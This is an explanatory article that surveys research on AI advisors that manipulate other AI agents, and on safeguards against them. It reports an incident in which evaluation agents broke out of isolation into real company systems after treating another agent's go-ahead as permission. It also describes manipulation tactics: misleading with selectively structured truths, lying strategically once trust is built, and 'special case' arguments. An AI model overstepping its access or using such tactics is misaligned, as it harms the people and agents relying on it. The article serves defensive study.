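# Protecting AI agents from manipulative advisors: exploration minimums, premature-commitment flags and counter-advisory signals

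## What is an adversarial advisor, and what are the three safeguards?

An adversarial advisor is an AI agent that sends recommendations to another AI agent to make it choose badly, or choose what serves someone else. The agent that receives the advice, called the decision agent, searches, writes code, spends money or approves changes. The advisor can do none of this, so it can influence the outcome only through its messages. Developers now deliberately pair agents with advisors because a good advisor can make a cheap agent much more capable, but a bad advisor can use the same channel. Three safeguards aim to limit the damage: a minimum amount of exploration before the agent may settle on an option, an alert when it appears to have settled too early, and a signal that warns against the advice or argues the other way.

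### How one agent advises another

Both agents are usually large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text and can also run code or open web pages when a developer connects them to tools. The decision agent works through its task step by step. At some steps, the advisor receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, and writes back a few sentences or a plan. The advice then becomes part of the input from which the decision agent produces its next action.

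In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, in which a cheap model does the work and a stronger one advises it. The system can consult the advisor before the next step, when progress stalls and it has to replan, and just before it delivers the final answer. A small separate controller learns when a consultation is worth its price, with at most four per task. The system then adds the advisor's assessment and recommended next steps to the cheap model's next instruction. On a 50-task test set from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, the cheap model solved 18% of the tasks alone and 48% with advice, while the strong model alone solved 62%. The cheap model with advice cost a little under half as much as the strong model.

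Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a similar arrangement. Its launch post, *The advisor strategy* (2026), reports that the small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, and 41.2% with the larger Opus as its advisor. Anthropic's documentation page, *Advisor tool*, recommends that the agent consult the advisor before committing to an approach, when it is stuck, and before declaring the task done. It recommends the early consultation because the advisor adds most of its value "before the approach crystallizes", which is also why a hostile advisor would want to speak then.

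The documentation also includes a suggested prompt that tells the working model to give the advice "serious weight". The model should depart from the advice if a step fails when tried, or if a primary source contradicts a specific claim. It should not treat a passing test of its own as evidence that the advice is wrong, and if its data conflict with the advice, it should raise the conflict with the advisor in another call. This is sensible guidance for a model with an honest and more capable advisor. If the advisor were hostile, the same rules would have the agent discount some of its own evidence and then give the advisor another chance to persuade it. When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the developer's program also receives the advice only in encrypted form, so a safeguard running in that program could not read it.

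Other researchers train a model specifically to advise. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The small model writes advice, a larger model that the researchers cannot modify uses it to answer, and the quality of the answer determines the small model's reward. An advisor trained this way raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 on a tax-calculation benchmark from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had been trained with a weaker and cheaper model in GPT-5.2's place. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to call the advisor. Their trained advisor raised a small model's success on questions that require combining several documents from about 22% to 47%. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*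 (2026), small advisors steer four agents, including a commercial one used in production for financial research.

Both reinforcement-learning methods reward advice for its effect on the other model's success at the task, but nothing in the procedure requires that choice of reward. If a company rewarded the advisor for sales of its own product, training would presumably favour whatever advice produced sales, whether or not the buyer's agent got a good deal.

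### Mistaken, biased and hostile advisors

An advisor can do harm unintentionally. Before Asawa and colleagues trained their tax advisor, its advice lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini from 64.8% to 52.0%. In *AdviSD* (2026), another study of trained advisors, advice from an untrained Gemini model on simulated telecom support lowered the system's score by 7.9 percentage points compared with having no advisor. Polezhaev and colleagues found the largest drop of the three in airline customer service, where a mid-sized model succeeded in 74% of attempts alone but only 49% with critiques from Agent-RRM, a model trained to assess and criticise agents' work. All of these advisors were meant to help, so they were mistaken rather than adversarial, though mistaken advice may harm the decision agent's performance just as much.

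A biased advisor has a stake in the outcome. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) places one on a simulated committee of five agents that rates four candidates. One member has a private affiliation with a candidate, and the other four are neutral and don't know about it. The affiliated member also submits ratings, so its role goes slightly beyond advising. Such an agent isn't necessarily trying to make the committee fail. If its candidate happens to be the best, its advice is good, which makes the bias hard to detect from past recommendations.

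An adversarial advisor tries to make the decision agent choose badly. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents on three tasks: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, picking the best deal among online listings that include a scam, and choosing which proposed code change to merge into a project. At every move, the advisor had the same information as the agent, plus the correct answer and a goal hidden from the agent. The agents were told only that its messages were suggestions from an external advisor. In the malicious condition, the researchers instructed the advisor to steer the agent away from the best choice or towards the worst one, and the agents' performance fell sharply.

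Biased and hostile advisors both count as adversarial, and both rely mainly on manipulation. Zaman and colleagues define manipulation as influencing a target by distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers evidence that the target can check, and coercion restricts what the target can do. An advisor that can only send messages has little opportunity for coercion, but it has plenty of opportunity to mislead without saying anything false, by withholding information or structuring true statements. Checking each claim for accuracy would therefore catch only some manipulation.

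Zaman and colleagues credit this definition to Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of AI models influencing human participants. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening the target's capacity to reason, whereas Zaman and colleagues judge only the model's output and make no claim about its intentions. Judging only the output is better suited to protecting a decision agent, because the agent has the messages but cannot inspect the motive behind them.

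### Why ignoring all advice is not the answer

A decision agent that ignores every message is safe from manipulation, but it does no better than its unadvised baseline, which is its performance on the same task with no advice. In the BrowseComp example, Haiku would lose more than half its score this way. An agent that obeys every message gets the full benefit of an honest advisor but also takes the full loss from a hostile one.

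Agents already fail some tasks because they neglect good advice. Sowietzki and colleagues attributed 58% of their system's remaining failures on SWE-bench mainly to ignored input. An LLM judge classified the failures, and human checks confirmed that in these cases the working model had received relevant advice but failed to act on it. A safeguard that made this agent warier of all advice could easily make it perform worse.

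The agent needs vigilance, which Robinson and colleagues describe as the ability to tell which information to use and which to discard. Any safeguard therefore needs two measurements. Harm recovered is the share of the loss from adversarial advice that the safeguard prevents. Benefit retained is the share of the gain from honest advice that remains when the safeguard is on. An agent that ignores all advice scores 100% on harm recovered and zero on benefit retained.

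### Choosing between options of unknown quality

Much of the theory behind the safeguards comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines, each of which pays out at a fixed rate unknown to the gambler. The gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it, and each play on a poor machine uses up a turn that could have gone to a better one.

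The gambler may pull a lever for exploration, which means trying an option to learn how good it is, or for exploitation, which means choosing the option that looks best on the evidence so far. A gambler who explores too little may settle on a poor machine after a lucky start, while one who explores too much keeps testing machines after the results have stopped being useful. One standard method, Upper Confidence Bound, makes an optimistic estimate of each option's success rate and always picks the option with the highest estimate. It raises the estimate more for options with few trials, so neglected options get another chance, and the increase shrinks as results come in.

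Regret measures the cost of choosing badly. Over T rounds it is

Regret = Σ (μ* − μₐ₍ₜ₎), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where μ* is the success rate of the best option and μₐ₍ₜ₎ is the success rate of the option chosen in round t. Because the formula uses true rates instead of actual wins, a gambler who picks the worse machine and gets lucky still incurs regret.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, used a two-option version with no advisor to study how LLM agents choose whom to rely on. For each of 50 arithmetic questions, an agent chose one of two other agents to answer it. One answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The choosing agent saw only how often it had used each and how well each had done.

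In this version of the example, the two helpers become services, A and B, and there is also a hostile advisor. The decision agent must complete 50 jobs and sends each one to a single service. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, independently on every job. The agent does not know these rates, but it sees whether each job succeeded. The advisor knows the rates and recommends B before each choice, whereas an honest advisor would recommend A. The advisor cannot run a job or alter a result, and the agent does not know the advisor's goal.

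Always choosing A gives 30 successes on average, compared with 25 for B. Each choice of B adds 0.1 to the regret, so an agent that follows the hostile advice throughout ends with a regret of 5. The loss is modest, and the small gap between A and B makes the advice hard to expose. B works half the time, so an agent that trusts the advisor sees plenty of successes. Even if the agent tries each service once, there is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that B succeeds and A fails, which would appear to confirm the advice. The advisor can strengthen this false impression by inventing failures of A, omitting failures of B, or quoting B's record over its best ten jobs.

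### Where the safeguards act

An exploration minimum sets how much the agent must test or inspect the alternatives before it may settle on one. For instance, the agent might have to send ten jobs to each of two services before it may favour either. The rule applies whatever the advisor recommends, so nobody has to work out beforehand whether the advisor is honest.

A premature-commitment flag is an automatic alert that goes off when the agent appears to be settling on an option, or soon after. It is meant to catch what *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls premature commitment, a term the paper uses only when early settling "forecloses useful revision". With the two services, the flag might go off if the agent had sent its first six jobs to B and none to A. An alert changes nothing by itself, so someone also has to decide what the agent must do when it gets one.

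A counter-advisory signal is a warning ("this advisor may have an interest in B") or an opposing recommendation ("try A") that the decision agent sees alongside the original advice, before choosing. The source of the signal is also an advisor, so it too can be wrong, biased or hostile.

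## How much does adversarial advice harm AI agents' decisions?

In the most direct test of this question, malicious advice cut the share of problems that AI agents solved from 71% to 31%, while honest advice raised it to 91%. Robinson and colleagues tested six recent models, each with a single advisor that sent short messages. Other experiments let the adversary work with allies, make longer arguments, choose when to lie, or argue back.

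### One hostile advisor on three tasks

The six decision agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 played the advisor throughout. Each agent attempted 4 web-navigation, 10 online-commerce and 10 code-merging problems alone, with a malicious advisor and with an honest one. In commerce and code merging, the agent chose one of four options. In web navigation, it followed links from page to page and could make up to four times as many moves as the shortest route required. The websites, listings and scams came from the real internet. For the code problems, an AI model wrote difficult code around realistic vulnerabilities.

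The advisor could write only one or two sentences per decision. It was instructed to give reasons rather than just ask for trust, and encouraged to appeal to emotion as well as logic. In one commerce problem, a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro was listed at about half the price of similar cars. The honest advisor treated the price as a reason for caution, while the malicious advisor urged the agent to "bank the $40k+ savings". An agent that checked the listing would have found that the malicious advisor had described the price accurately.

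These are the solve rates that Robinson and colleagues report, averaged over the six models:

| Task | Alone | Malicious advice | Honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 problems) | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online commerce (10 problems) | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging (10 problems) | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average of the three tasks | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the agents' success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, or 57% of the rate they achieved alone. This average gives each task equal weight, so the four web problems count for as much as the ten in commerce. Weighting every problem equally would make the drop about 38 points. In commerce, the advised agents did a little worse than an agent picking at random, which would find the best of four deals 25% of the time.

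Every model did worse on every task when the advisor was malicious, but the size of the loss varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 10 points in code merging, but in web navigation it went from solving 75% of the problems to solving none. Being good at a task did not reliably protect a model. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash both solved all four web problems alone, but with malicious advice DeepSeek solved 25% and Gemini 75%. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, solve rates without an advisor correlated only weakly with solve rates under malicious advice, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = .28, p = .25). Eighteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, so skill may still help.

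Honest advice raised the solve rate by 19.9 points, about half as much as malicious advice lowered it. Part of this asymmetry arises because an agent that already solves 71% of its problems can gain at most 29 points. If an agent cannot tell honest advisors from malicious ones, these averages suggest that taking advice raises its solve rate on average as long as fewer than about one advisor in three is malicious (19.9 ÷ 60.5 = 0.33). This calculation treats all failures as equally harmful, though merging a security hole into a company's code may do far more harm than missing the best deal on a phone. When failures can be that serious, even a small share of malicious advisors could outweigh the benefit of honest advice.

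The experiment favored the adversary in several ways. The adversary knew the correct answer in web navigation and code merging, and in commerce its prompt named the bad deal it had to promote. A hostile advisor outside the laboratory might not know which option is best, and would sometimes recommend it by accident. The agents also had few ways to check what they read. They could not run the code they were choosing between, and the web-navigation prompt included the warning that "indecisive, repetitive exploration is unhelpful". That prompt also presented the task as a game, which may have made the agents less careful than they would be with a real computer at stake.

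In other respects the adversary was weak. GPT-5 is older than the models it was misleading, it had no special training in manipulation, and its advice was limited to two sentences. The 40.6-point loss is therefore an estimate for a well-informed but untrained adversary on 24 problems, and the loss in other settings could be larger or smaller. In a supplementary test on ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, malicious advice lowered the average solve rate by 20 points, and two of the six models did no worse.

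### Agents that could judge the advice they followed

Robinson and colleagues repeated the experiment to test whether the agents followed bad advice because they could not recognise it. Before the agent saw the outcome of an advised action, the researchers asked the model to rate that action from −1 (completely against the goal of the task) to 1 (the best possible step towards it). The malicious advisor's actions received an average rating of −0.47, and the honest advisor's received +0.54. The difference was statistically significant for all six models and for the pooled ratings within each task.

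The researchers conclude that the agents failed because they naively trusted the advice, not because they couldn't evaluate it. They suggest that this trust may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer and can teach it to go along with whatever it is told. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it gives some support to the conclusion that trust was the problem. The agents solved most problems alone under equally terse instructions, so the answer format cannot explain the failures, and a short warning that the advice might be manipulative restored part of the lost performance.

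The average ratings combine cases where agents followed the advice with cases where they resisted it, so a low average could hide high ratings in the cases where they followed it. In commerce, however, the agents must often have picked deals that they would have rated negatively if asked. They chose correctly 22% of the time under malicious advice, and the bad deals received an average rating of −0.48. Even if every correct choice went with the lowest possible rating, −1, the remaining ratings would still average about −0.33, provided that the ratings came from comparable trials. For code merging, the same calculation allows a slightly positive average, so agents may have rated the advice favorably when they followed it.

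The ratings are also less useful in some cases than the overall averages suggest. In web navigation, where nearly every page looked suspicious, the models gave even the honest advisor's links an average of only +0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful actions a mild −0.17. Clear ratings also did not guarantee resistance to malicious advice. Gemini separated good from bad actions most sharply and lost the least to such advice, but Grok 4.5 rated harmful actions almost as low as Gemini did and still lost 37 points.

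A real incident in July 2026 followed a similar course. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Robinson and colleagues, who quote from OpenAI's published report, one agent had reasoned that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with an artificial deadline, which it treated as permission.

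### Several hostile advisors at once

When a decision agent consults several advisors, a single liar has to compete with the others. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. Five peer agents each gave an answer and a one-sentence reason, and a representative agent read all five before choosing its own answer. The peers could affect the result only through these messages, so they acted as advisors. The researchers told some of the peers to argue for the same wrong answer, even if this meant inventing facts or authorities.

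The questions came from three existing benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with short stories about people. In its ambiguous version, the story does not contain the answer and the correct response is "unknown", while in its clear version the story settles the matter. MMLU-Pro contains difficult exam questions with ten options each. MetaTool asks whether a request requires an external tool, and if so which one. For GPT-4o, with peers that were also GPT-4o, Ko and colleagues report the following accuracy:

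| Questions | Alone | 0 hostile peers of 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, race and ethnicity, clear | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 59.7% | 51.6% |
| BBQ, gender identity, ambiguous | 95.9% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 82.7% | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and mathematics | 46.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |

One or two adversaries did GPT-4o little harm. On the science questions, it still did better with two hostile peers and three honest ones than alone. Its accuracy dropped once adversaries formed a majority, and when all five peers were hostile, it often gave up answers it would easily have found alone. But because the number of peers stayed at five, the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding an adversary from that of losing an honest peer. An agent that only counted votes would show much the same pattern.

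Smaller models lost accuracy with fewer hostile peers. Two were enough to cut Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on the clear gender questions from 83% to 65%. Accuracy also fell for o4-mini, which is trained to reason at length before answering. With GPT-4o as the adversary, it answered 98.6% of the ambiguous questions about race correctly against two hostile peers, 66.8% against three and 27.8% against five.

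The adversaries' ability also mattered. When three of the five peers were hostile, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 29.9% on MMLU-Pro if the adversaries used the same model and 22.6% if they used the larger Qwen2.5 14B. The 14B model scored 31.3% against copies of itself and 37.4% against the smaller model. An agent that consults a stronger model for its better judgement therefore faces a more persuasive adversary if that model turns hostile. Ko and colleagues also found that Qwen agents sometimes lost more accuracy to adversaries from their own model family than to GPT-4o, which is generally more capable. They suggest that an argument is more persuasive when it resembles the agent's own style, though they did not test style separately.

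To study length, the researchers used one adversary and expanded its argument from a single sentence to three paragraphs. On the clear gender questions, lengthening the argument from about 53 words to about 254 lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 81.4% to 71.9%. On the clear race questions, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 81.2%. The effect was much weaker on the exam questions, where the same model lost less than two percentage points in every group of MMLU-Pro, and it lost almost nothing on the ambiguous BBQ questions. In one published example, the honest peers gave short reasons while the adversary wrote five sentences, so its argument also stood out as the longest.

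Rhetoric had mixed effects. One adversary claimed expertise, one presented a structured logical case and one appealed to emotion, and each style was compared with plain arguments for the same wrong answer. None of the styles reliably increased the harm to Qwen2.5 7B, and on some questions they reduced it. Qwen2.5 14B was more susceptible to claims of expertise and to logical presentation on the MMLU-Pro questions. All three styles hurt it by up to 7 points on the ambiguous BBQ questions but made no difference on the clear ones. The larger model apparently picked up on faked signs of credibility that the smaller one missed.

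The prompt probably exaggerates the agents' deference. The representative agent was instructed to choose the correct answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and the accompanying instructions described its job as combining their views into one conclusion. An agent that goes along with five unanimous peers is therefore partly following instructions. For example, on MetaTool's yes-or-no question about whether a tool is necessary, Qwen2.5 14B scored 56.0% with one hostile peer and 8.8% with three, far below chance. Most of the models are also old, so the absolute figures may not apply to current systems.

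### An advisor that chooses when to lie

The hostile advisors in both studies tried to mislead on every question. A more patient advisor could give good advice for a while and lie only when the lie would do the most damage. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built such an advisor and tested it on people in *Learning to Lie*. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so its score depended on how well it judged whom to trust.

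For the first ten rounds, the assistant gave correct answers 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it was an adversary without the teams knowing. In each of these rounds, it predicted how the team's trust would change and chose the answer, right or wrong, that it expected to do the most damage over the rounds ahead. When it gave a wrong answer, it sided with the team member who had been most accurate so far and was wrong in that round, so the answer had the support of a credible teammate.

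The researchers tried two ways of predicting trust. One used a neural network trained on the behaviour of earlier teams. The other extended a psychological model in which trust depends on the successes and failures that a person has seen. In the basic form of that model, the expected level of trust is

Trust = (1 + w₁s) / (2 + w₁s + w₂f),

where s is the number of correct answers so far, f is the number of wrong ones, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly people react to each. Suppose that both weights are 1 and that the assistant has been right eight times and wrong twice. Trust then stands at 9/12, or 0.75. One lie lowers it to 9/13, or 0.69, and a correct answer in the next round brings it back to 10/14, or 0.71. Every lie costs the assistant some influence and every honest answer restores a little, so the adversary has to decide which questions are worth the cost.

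The neural network and the psychological model both harmed the teams, and Musaffar and colleagues judge the neural network more dangerous. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that the psychological model predicted whom people would trust almost as well, so an attacker may need little data about its target. Participants noticed the failures and, on average, gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but this did not prevent the damage.

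The researchers measured the harm by comparing each team's average score before and after the attack began, so anything else that changed during the session, such as tiredness, could also have affected the scores. The harm was measured in human teams, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. The researchers also had LLMs replay the game, but withheld the trivia questions because the models had probably seen the answers in training. The models received the record of who had been right, the team's chat and the answers, and then divided the points. This setup tests how a model distributes trust when it can't work out the answer itself.

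### An advisor that argues back

In the experiments on AI agents so far, the agent read the advice and chose without questioning the advisor. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a leader agent instead discussed an engineering problem with an advisor, announced a preliminary decision, and then reconsidered before making it final. In the basic version, the problem was to calculate how much pressure water loses as it flows slowly through a 10-metre pipe. The answer depends on a friction factor, which for smooth, slow flow is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent the flow is. The misleading advisor insisted on 25 instead of 64. With a Reynolds number of 1,000, the correct pressure loss is 0.32 pascals, but the advisor's formula gives 0.125, which is about 60% too low.

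The leader adopted the advisor's answer in 43% of 30 trials, rejected it in 47% and reached no decision in 10%. It reached the correct result in 12 of the 14 trials in which it rejected the advisor's answer. Because there were so few trials, Wiesmeier and colleagues put the true rate of misleading anywhere between 20% and 70%. The leader had probably been warned about misleading advice, since several of the instructions they tried include such a warning and they list "no warning" as a departure from the basic version. The 43% measures how often the leader adopted the advisor's answer, so it cannot be compared directly with the drop in solve rates that Robinson and colleagues measured.

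The researchers also varied the advisor's instructions. The most successful strategy was to argue that the wrong formula was valid only in this special case, which did not contradict the leader's general knowledge of the subject. When the advisor worked out its own way to mislead, the leader reached no decision in about 67% of trials, which could be enough for an adversary that only wants the task to fail.

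Two published conversations show how the advice could succeed or fail, though two examples cannot establish a cause. In the first, the leader set out its method and asked for the advisor's view before calculating anything. When the advisor proposed its formula, the leader noted that it applied only to smooth flow, confirmed that the flow was smooth, and used the formula without checking the formula itself. When the leader reconsidered, it found everything consistent and confirmed the wrong answer. In the second conversation, the leader had already calculated 0.32 pascals before the advisor spoke. It also ran the advisor's formula, saw that the result was far lower, and kept its own.

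## Why do agents commit too early, and how does an advisor gain from it?

An agent that settles on one option stops learning about the others, so an unlucky first result can keep it from the best option for the rest of the task. In several experiments, LLM agents settled after only a few tries. A hostile advisor might therefore need to sway only the first few decisions, though this is an inference, since those experiments included no hostile advisor.

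### Settling on one helper

The success rates for services A and B come from a delegation experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which an agent repeatedly chose which of two helpers should answer a question. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times with each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5), with 50 rounds per run. The agent tended to give nearly all the questions in a run to one helper. It usually settled on that helper within the first few rounds, and in many runs it settled on the worse one. Upper Confidence Bound, the standard method that retries neglected options, sent most questions to the better helper and still tried the other occasionally.

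When one helper succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, even a careful chooser will sometimes favour the worse one, but bad luck cannot explain all the results. Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly all its questions to the worse helper even when the success rates were 10% and 50%. GPT-5 spread its choices more widely than the other two models in several settings, but it still too often settled on a helper after little testing.

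The prompt gave the agents the information they needed to explore, including both helpers' records and a reminder that a helper with very few attempts "may be underexplored". Choi and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B more help in a version where the helpers succeeded 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, the model mostly chose the worse helper in the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. Adding the Upper Confidence Bound formula to the prompt reduced this to 23%, and having a calculator compute the scores reduced it to zero. The model could act on a good exploration rule, but it didn't adopt one unprompted or calculate one reliably. The researchers made this comparison only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

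A simple rule can produce the same lock-in. Suppose an agent always picks the service with the better record so far, and B succeeds on its first job while A fails. A's record is now 0%, and B's can never fall that low, however many later jobs it fails, so the agent never tries A again. Choi and colleagues prove that, in a case they constructed, such an agent's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas regret under MACE, their own exploration method, grows more slowly.

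### Slow learning and nearly fixed choices

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) examined how agents respond to success and failure after they have settled on an option. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 played a game in which they repeatedly chose which of two planets to visit in search of gold. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials in every condition.

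In one version, both planets gave a reward on 25% of visits, so neither was the better choice. People playing this kind of game divide their visits about evenly. The models almost always visited planet X first, and small early differences then grew into fixed preferences. A run counted as stubborn if the model made at least 80% of its visits to one planet. Under the strictest sampling settings, 97% of DeepSeek's runs were stubborn, as were 95% of Gemini's and 90% of GPT-4.1's. After a visit with no reward, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

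Wang and colleagues fitted a standard psychological model of learning to these choices. Each planet has an estimated value, which starts at zero and changes only when the player visits:

New value = old value + A × (reward − old value).

The learning rate A sets how strongly each result changes the estimate, and it was between 0.09 and 0.22 in this version of the game. With a learning rate of 0.1, and a reward of 1 for gold and 0 for nothing, finding gold once raises the value of planet X from 0 to 0.1. Ten visits in a row without gold then lower it only to about 0.035, still above the 0 assigned to an unvisited planet Y. A player that nearly always picks the planet with the higher value would stay on X throughout.

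A second number in the model measures how consistently the player picks the higher-valued option. The estimates reached the upper limit the researchers had set, so the fit shows that choices were very consistent, but not exactly how consistent. The researchers think the choices really were nearly deterministic, though they acknowledge that a different model might explain the behaviour better.

Rigidity did little harm when one planet was clearly better. When X gave a reward on 75% of visits and Y on 25%, the models under strict settings chose X at least 95% of the time and earned close to the maximum expected reward. Their habit of starting with X also helped. An adversary would gain more from a choice like the one between A and B, where the gap is small and early results often make the worse option look better.

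The game allowed only a one-character answer, so the models could not reason before choosing, which may have made them more rigid. But Choi and colleagues let their agents reason first and found a similar pattern.

### Why raising the temperature did not help

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, may do little to prevent early commitment. If a model gives X a 99.9% chance at temperature 1, doubling the temperature lowers that chance only to about 97%. The model would then try Y about once in 32 visits, and with a low learning rate it would learn little from each try. In the game with equal planets, DeepSeek at the highest temperature still chose the same planet again after about 85% of its empty visits.

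Gemini switched more often, but indiscriminately. When X was the better planet, the highest temperature made Gemini switch after 51% of its failures and 32% of its successes. It chose X on 65% of visits, down from 98% under strict settings, and its average reward fell from about 74 to 50. To explore usefully, Gemini would have had to spend the extra visits on the planet it knew less about, and stop once it was clear which planet was better.

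Some of Gemini's answers were also neither X nor Y, and the researchers scored these as failures. These invalid answers made up only around 2% of the total. Two lost visits in 100 can directly account for at most about two of the 24 lost rewards, so most of the loss must have come from choosing the worse planet. The researchers instead attribute the fall in reward to the invalid answers.

### Newer models explore better on some tasks

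These models are now old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even GPT-5 is more than a year old. Tests published since August 2026 include newer models and have more mixed results.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options with different names and measured regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.15, about the same as the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm at 0.15. OLMo-3.1 scored worse, at 0.29. Rewards in this comparison did not vary randomly, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. That is far easier than distinguishing a service that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time.

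The researchers then named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Regret rose to 0.79 for both Qwen and OLMo, and to 0.27 for Gemini. The names gave no information about the rewards, yet they stopped Qwen from exploring as it had easily done with neutral names. An advisor's message might have a similar effect, because it also attaches appealing words to an option before the agent has tried it. Each condition had only ten runs, and none included an advisor.

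When measurements are noisy, newer models can also settle too early by repeatedly testing a few familiar options. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) asked five models to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants with 60 measurements, each of which could test a new variant or repeat an earlier test. On artificial data, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats, compared with 24% to 38% for two simple scripted strategies. On one set of real protein data, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of only 3.9 different variants, and DeepSeek tested 2.4.

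Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It used just 14% of its measurements on repeats and often chose its winner after a single reading, which could have been a lucky one. GPT-6.1 Sol's share, 44%, was closest to that of the scripted strategies, but on the artificial data all five models chose a worse variant than either script did. Giving the models a list of untried variants reduced repeats by the three that had repeated most, which suggests they had partly run out of ideas about what to try next. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the older Qwen2.5-7B, which often settled on the first good point it found in a search and made most of its remaining tries nearby.

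Some models check too much when they know the rules. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios involving unreliable partners, with prompts that stated the costs and the rules for how partners performed. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other six models tended to pay for unnecessary checks. In 32 scenarios where a check cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Unlike the agents in the delegation experiment, these models didn't have to discover the rules, but the results are still evidence against treating early commitment as a fixed trait of LLM agents.

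### When agents stand firm and when they give way

The same model can show both stubbornness and the readiness to follow bad advice that other experiments found, although the two seem at odds. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind and University College London, observed this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. A model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave it an answer supposedly from another LLM, along with that LLM's accuracy, and let it change its mind. They had invented the other LLM and set both its answer and its accuracy.

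When advice disagreed with its first answer, the main model, Gemma 3 12B, switched 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, seeing it no longer made Gemma less likely to switch, so Gemma apparently stuck with the answer because it was its own.

Gemma was also too sensitive to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as probability theory justified, whereas agreeing advice changed it by about the right amount. In a choice between two options, an ideal reasoner should switch only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If it is 80% confident and an advisor who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

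(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. Gemma usually switched in this situation unless its confidence was above about 96%. When the prompt described the advisor as no better than a coin toss, Gemma still usually switched if it was less than 77% confident.

Many of the answers Gemma gave up must have been correct. The researchers designed the questions so that the model would get about 75% right. Opposing advice contradicted its first answer, so that advice was right only about a quarter of the time, whatever accuracy the prompt claimed. If Gemma was right on 75 of 100 questions and kept only 15 of its answers, it must have abandoned at least 60 correct ones. The advisor offered no arguments, but it otherwise resembled a hostile advisor with false credentials.

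GPT-4o and o1-preview also switched less when they could see their own answers, and GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice. All these models are from early 2025 or before, and the test used single questions instead of long tasks.

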